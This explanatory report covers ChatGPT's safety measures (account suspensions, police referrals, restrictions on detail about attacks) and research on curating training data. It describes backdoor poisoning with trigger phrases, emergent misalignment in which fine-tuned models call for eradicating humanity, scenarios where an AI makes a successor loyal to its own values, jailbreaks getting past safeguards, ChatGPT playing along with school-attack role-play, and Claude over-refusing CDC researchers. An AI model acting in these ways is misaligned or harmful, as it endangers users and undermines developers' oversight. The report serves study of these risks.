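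OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a similar measure, which the company introduced on 16 November, for requests for child sexual abuse material. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* explains that ChatGPT stops the conversation, shows a warning and hides the chat from the user's history. OpenAI may also suspend the account, and the user can appeal the suspension. The measure does not yet cover voice mode, the desktop apps or accounts for businesses and schools, so safeguards against the same request can differ between versions of ChatGPT.

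Even when a company detects a dangerous user, suspending the account doesn't stop that person from opening another. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools flagged a user's graphic descriptions of gun violence, and several human reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert the police. Dupré recounts in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that the leaders chose to deactivate the account, and the user opened a new one. In February 2026, this person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Nobody can know whether calling the police would have prevented the attack.

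According to HeadTopics, Brian Fishman, who heads strategic risks policy at OpenAI, told the Southport Inquiry that the company had not found the credible and imminent planning it required for a police referral. OpenAI has since said it would refer such an account today.

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a meeting at which OpenAI staff discussed about ten cases to decide when to contact the police. Investigators wanted to refer far more than the usual 15 to 30 cases a year, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI noted that too many referrals could also do harm, such as distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. One case concerned a Texas teenager who had spent hours role-playing an attack on his school while ChatGPT played along. OpenAI didn't report him,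 and employees know of no violence by him since.

In hindsight, silence looks like a grave error in the first case and perhaps a defensible choice in the second. But the reviewers had to decide without knowing either outcome, and the Texas conversations look at least as alarming in Mint's account. An earlier safeguard clearly failed in those conversations, because ChatGPT could have stopped the role-play without anyone having to predict what the teenager would do.

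OpenAI now reports more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. A year at that pace would be at least 27 times the earlier level. Bot Mutiny notes that the company does not break referrals down by outcome, so the increase shows a change in policy but not how many attacks or mistaken police visits resulted.

Alerting someone close to the user is a less drastic step. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI was working on letting people name trusted contacts. It also cited a mother's account that ChatGPT did not encourage her 29-year-old daughter to kill herself, but did not report her as a danger to herself either, as a therapist would have had to. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. It is also working on alerts for paused accounts. Such alerts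 may help less when the relative is part of the problem, as in an abusive home.

### Over-refusal and privacy

Other parts of the October announcement rely less on judging the user's intentions. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even when other websites have it, and will not reconstruct the attacks or compare their harm in detail. These limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* quotes OpenAI's concern that detailed comparisons "could amplify an attacker's notoriety". ChatGPT will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when they show no sign of violent intent.

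A fixed rule like this has an advantage in the conversations that other layers handle worst. In *Fake Friend*, researchers often overcame a refusal by giving an innocent-sounding reason, but that cannot work against a rule that applies whatever the reason. A sequence of harmless-looking questions should also fail if the final answer is off limits to everyone. But the rule denies the same answer to historians, journalists and people who work to prevent attacks. The limits for teenagers depend on age prediction, so an adult mistaken for a teenager also loses access until they verify their age.

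The Polish site Chip.pl considers the changes necessary but suspects that OpenAI mainly wants to protect itself from lawsuits. The changes could work whatever the motive, but OpenAI has published no test results for them, and they were due to start rolling out only in the weeks after the announcement.

Over-refusal can itself do serious harm. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. It also reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. A product can therefore block people who protect the public and still fail to stop someone determined. Stricter filters alone would make over-refusal worse. Verifying researchers'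 identities might reduce it, but would require collecting more information about users.

The best argument for more intervention is that some harms are irreversible, while most false alarms can be corrected. A student who is wrongly refused help can look elsewhere, and a suspended user can appeal. The company may also be the only party that knows of a threat. OpenAI staff who read the Tumbler Ridge messages were alarmed eight months before the attack, but no one outside the company had the chance to act.

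The best argument for restraint is that these cases are rare, which also makes them hard to find. To catch a handful of attackers, a company has to scan the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, and it will suspect many who have done nothing wrong. If users learn that confiding a dark thought may bring the police, some will stop doing it, perhaps including those who most need help. The chatbot could then no longer offer them hotline numbers and calm advice.

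Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* argues that treating teenagers' safety and privacy as always in conflict is too simple, but acknowledges that others have used child safety as a pretext to weaken privacy. Some safeguards support this view, since break reminders, better-trained replies and fixed limits on dangerous detail don't require reporting anything to anyone. Police referrals intrude on privacy the most, and they should require the strongest evidence and a human decision.

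OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. To judge the trade-off, outsiders would need to know not only the number of referrals and suspensions, but also how many suspensions OpenAI reversed on appeal, how many referrals led the police to a real threat, and how many later attackers its systems had never flagged.

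## How much curated training data prevents

All these guardrails act on a model that has already learned to write harmful text. Developers can also act earlier by choosing what the model learns from. They can remove harmful documents before pretraining or pick good examples for post-training.

Either kind of curation could have one of three effects. It could remove an ability, so that the model can't produce the harmful content whatever the user writes. It could weaken a tendency, so that the content becomes less likely in every context. Or it could suppress the tendency only in ordinary conversations, so that the model still behaves badly in unusual ones. For example, a chatbot trained to answer "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" may still say "Sydney" if a user insists on it. Researchers can't distinguish these effects by asking only the direct question, so they also have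 to test the model under pressure.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The best evidence that filtering can remove an ability comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mainly at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents related to biological weapons.

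The filter had two steps. First, a program searched each document for terms from a list that Llama 3.3 70B had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. It kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the collection. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then classified the rest. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

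The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Such tests can reward guessing. On the original set, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder format that never shows the model the options together. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

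The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. Filtering was still effective after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. One of these safeguards, *circuit breaking*, trains a finished model to scramble its activations on dangerous subjects. It quickly lost its effect even when they trained the model further on unrelated Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking had apparently suppressed the knowledge, while filtering had kept the model from acquiring it.

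Ten thousand training steps took only about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker who gets that far could probably continue. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The sensitive documents and test questions they borrowed from earlier work cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Resistance to further training matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Users of a commercial chatbot change the context instead, and filtering the training data leaves a large gap there. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still understand a text containing facts they lacked. Circuit breaking blocked this use of supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood further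 training and supplied text together.

A user can restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data by pasting in a document, and a search tool can do so without the user's help. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds less danger in such cases, because people could read the document themselves. This is somewhat reassuring about weapons, but much less so about delusions and flattery. In those cases, the user supplies the false claim about Sydney or the suspicion of colleagues, and the model needs no rare knowledge to agree.

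### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Training has been less effective at removing insults and hatred. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that some prompts still brought it out. The training had mainly changed how the models usually behaved.

Removing such text before pretraining can even be counterproductive, according to Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up as much as 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores on one of their two tests, from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

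| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering of activations | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text did worse than the clean model when neither was corrected, but better under every correction tested. Raising the share of 4chan text beyond about 10% generally made the corrected models worse again. Curated post-training had little effect on the clean model, as neither kind lowered its score by more than three points.

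Li and colleagues explain the result with dot products. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The researchers define the *entanglement* of a concept as

E = max |v · u|

where v is the concept's direction, u is the direction of any other concept, and both have length one. Suppose toxicity points along (1, 0) and medical vocabulary along (0.8, 0.6). The dot product is 0.8, so pushing activations away from toxicity also removes much of the medical vocabulary. If medical vocabulary pointed along (0.2, 0.98), the same push would do little damage. In a tiny model built to test the idea, concepts with little training data were more entangled than the others, and adding data reduced the difference. A model that has read enough abuse may therefore represent it distinctly enough for developers to suppress it cleanly.

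Strong steering still made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering makes a better case for the method. The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, though only very slightly on the second, and its text prediction suffered less. The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Under strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time. All of these models were also very small, and software rated their toxicity.

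O'Brien and colleagues speculate about why the two sets of results differ. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, and a model may need to recognise such behaviour to avoid it. This explanation fits another of their tests, in which models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxicity did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones.

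### What models read about AI

Pretraining text also includes much about AI, from films about murderous computers to research on how a model might deceive its developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that is told it is an AI assistant behaves like the AIs described in its training text. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, trained on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. For one model, they removed most text about AI. For two others, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly in one case and well in the other.

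The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was *misaligned*, meaning it went against what the developers intended. An example is secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios matched by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
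| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The last column is the stronger evidence because no added document described those scenarios, yet the model chose the misaligned action only 6% of the time. The documents about bad AIs had no effect there. Their 51% in the first column is what random guessing would produce, so it does not show that the model preferred to behave badly.

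The benefit remained after both models went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on text about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one at this stage, which resembles the 4chan result. Adding the good examples in the last 1% of base-model training achieved most of the improvement, so developers might not have to start from scratch. Training on the good examples lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four points.

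These results suggest that pretraining text can change a model's tendencies and not only how it usually expresses them. But each test was a single message with two fixed answers, so the tests can't show whether the model would keep behaving well through a long argument with a user. Tice and colleagues also report that their method did not protect models against later training on bad data.

### Narrow training with broad effects

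A small amount of harmful training data can change a model's behavior broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also changed its answers to questions unrelated to programming. The data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each followed by code with a security flaw (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The resulting model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Researchers call this spread of harmful behavior beyond the training task *emergent misalignment*.

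Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones, which is a problem for data curation because reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

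A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted in much the same way. The bad data strengthened a direction inside the models associated with toxic characters, and steering along that direction could cause or suppress the misalignment. The training may therefore bring out a role the base model already contained rather than teach it a new one.

Good data can reverse the effect just as easily. After training on insecure code, about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment. However, Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some repairs hid emergent misalignment without removing it. The repaired models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained certain triggers, so curation had changed only how they usually behaved.

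Later studies found effects of different sizes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, used data with no malicious content. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned, and after training on scatological preferences, 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) were. But nearly a quarter of the first model's 1,200 answers were incoherent, so general damage to the model may explain part of the result.

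*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow training but found it more brittle than earlier work implied. It suggests that the misalignment may partly reflect surface features of the training data and how researchers score answers. Most studies ask a language model to rate each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and count the answer as misaligned if alignment is below 30 and coherence is above 50. Using a different judge or threshold can substantially change the measured rate of misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect was uneven across questions and that a model's activations before the narrow training could partly predict where it would appear.

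Domingues and colleagues tried to fix these problems in November 2026. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. They excluded test items close to the training subject. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on good answers to the same prompts. These models showed almost no misalignment, which supports the view that the bad answers caused the misalignment in the others. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways, so a developer who looks only at the overall rate could miss a model that had become especially deceptive.

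Bad examples can also have a broad effect without any training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) placed eight examples of bad financial or sports advice in the context and then asked about other subjects. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 4.1 were susceptible, and the prompt's framing of the examples affected the result. Developers cannot control what users put in a conversation the way they can clean their own training data.

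### Two hundred and fifty planted documents

Curation is harder still when somebody plants bad data on purpose, which researchers call *poisoning*. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much planted text an attacker needs. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the training text. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

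With 250 planted documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. The number of planted documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the training data, as Hillel and colleagues also found for hostile ratings.

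Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in post-training. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. How well the trigger worked depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. A user who knew the phrase could get harmful replies at once. Other users would be unlikely to notice, because the model behaved normally without the trigger and usually with similar phrases.

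A filter that catches a high percentage of planted text may therefore not be enough. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents and the filter finds 99% of them, 250 remain. But false alarms do much less harm in training data than in live conversations. O'Brien and colleagues discarded more than 8% of their documents without measurable harm to unrelated abilities, while a chatbot that blocked 8% of its users would be a failure. Gibberish is also easy to find. Documents that look like ordinary writing would be harder to recognise, but the study doesn't show whether 250 of them could teach a more complicated behaviour.

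The study shows how easily a trigger can enter a base model during pretraining. The researchers did not test whether such a trigger survives realistic post-training, so the study does not show that one could survive in a finished commercial chatbot. In smaller tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the triggers.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A filter can at least search for a trigger phrase, but in an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) there was nothing suspicious to find. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

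1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often named cats as its favourite animal, although it had never seen the instruction or the word. Cloud and colleagues found this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Others later found it in Google's Gemma 3. Domingues and colleagues list the work among studies that induced emergent misalignment, so the concern goes beyond favourite animals.

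Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment in open models and argue that the effect depends on a shortcut called *LoRA*. Instead of changing every weight in a matrix W₀, LoRA leaves the matrix alone and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

Here r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets the size of the change. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full training adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only 64,000. Because LoRA adjusts so few weights, the student may learn the teacher's number patterns through a change that also affects its preferences. The effect was usually strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They did not find the effect in Llama 3.1.

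The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate was 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. In another test, the system prompt identified the student as ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 0.9% when the researchers switched to Qwen's usual prompt. The student had acquired a preference that certain words in the context could activate, rather than a general preference for wolves.

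Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unreliable way to pass on traits. Their results still give some reason for concern, because LoRA is common and a company could easily use the same system prompt in training and in its product. They also could not examine the training method behind the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 results, since OpenAI does not publish the details of its training service. A developer who uses one model to write training data for another would be safer testing the second model's behaviour than trusting a dataset because it looks clean.

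### Harmful replies from harmless documents

Most of the harmful conduct in the audits and chat logs required no planted data or rare knowledge. Suppose a teenager with an eating disorder asks a chatbot for a very strict diet. The chatbot can draw the facts from nutrition textbooks, the structure from athletes' training plans, and the encouraging tone from messages between friends. A filter that checks documents one at a time has no reason to remove any of these, because each is harmless alone and the harm comes from combining them for this teenager.

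Fiction raises the same difficulty. The character that encouraged violence on Character.AI came from a comic series, and Grok's memory implant "between dimensions" would be ordinary in a science-fiction novel. Developers could remove violent and fantastical stories from the training text, but the chatbot would then be less useful to novelists and might be worse at recognising a user who had lost touch with reality. Tice and colleagues used a filter for text about AI and evil machines that flagged 9.3% of the documents, but removing them reduced misaligned choices much less than adding good stories did.

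Agreeable habits are the hardest to filter out, because people value them in most conversations. Developers also reinforce them in post-training, sometimes through users' own ratings. Whether agreement is harmful depends on what the user said. "Yes, you're right, it's Sydney" is a good reply to someone who says Sydney is Australia's largest city, but a bad one to someone who says it is the capital. Deleting that reply from the training data would remove a good answer to the first person without preventing a bad answer to the second, since the model could agree in other words. Examples in which the assistant confirms the first claim and corrects the second could teach the model the difference, but an insistent user can still pressure it to agree.
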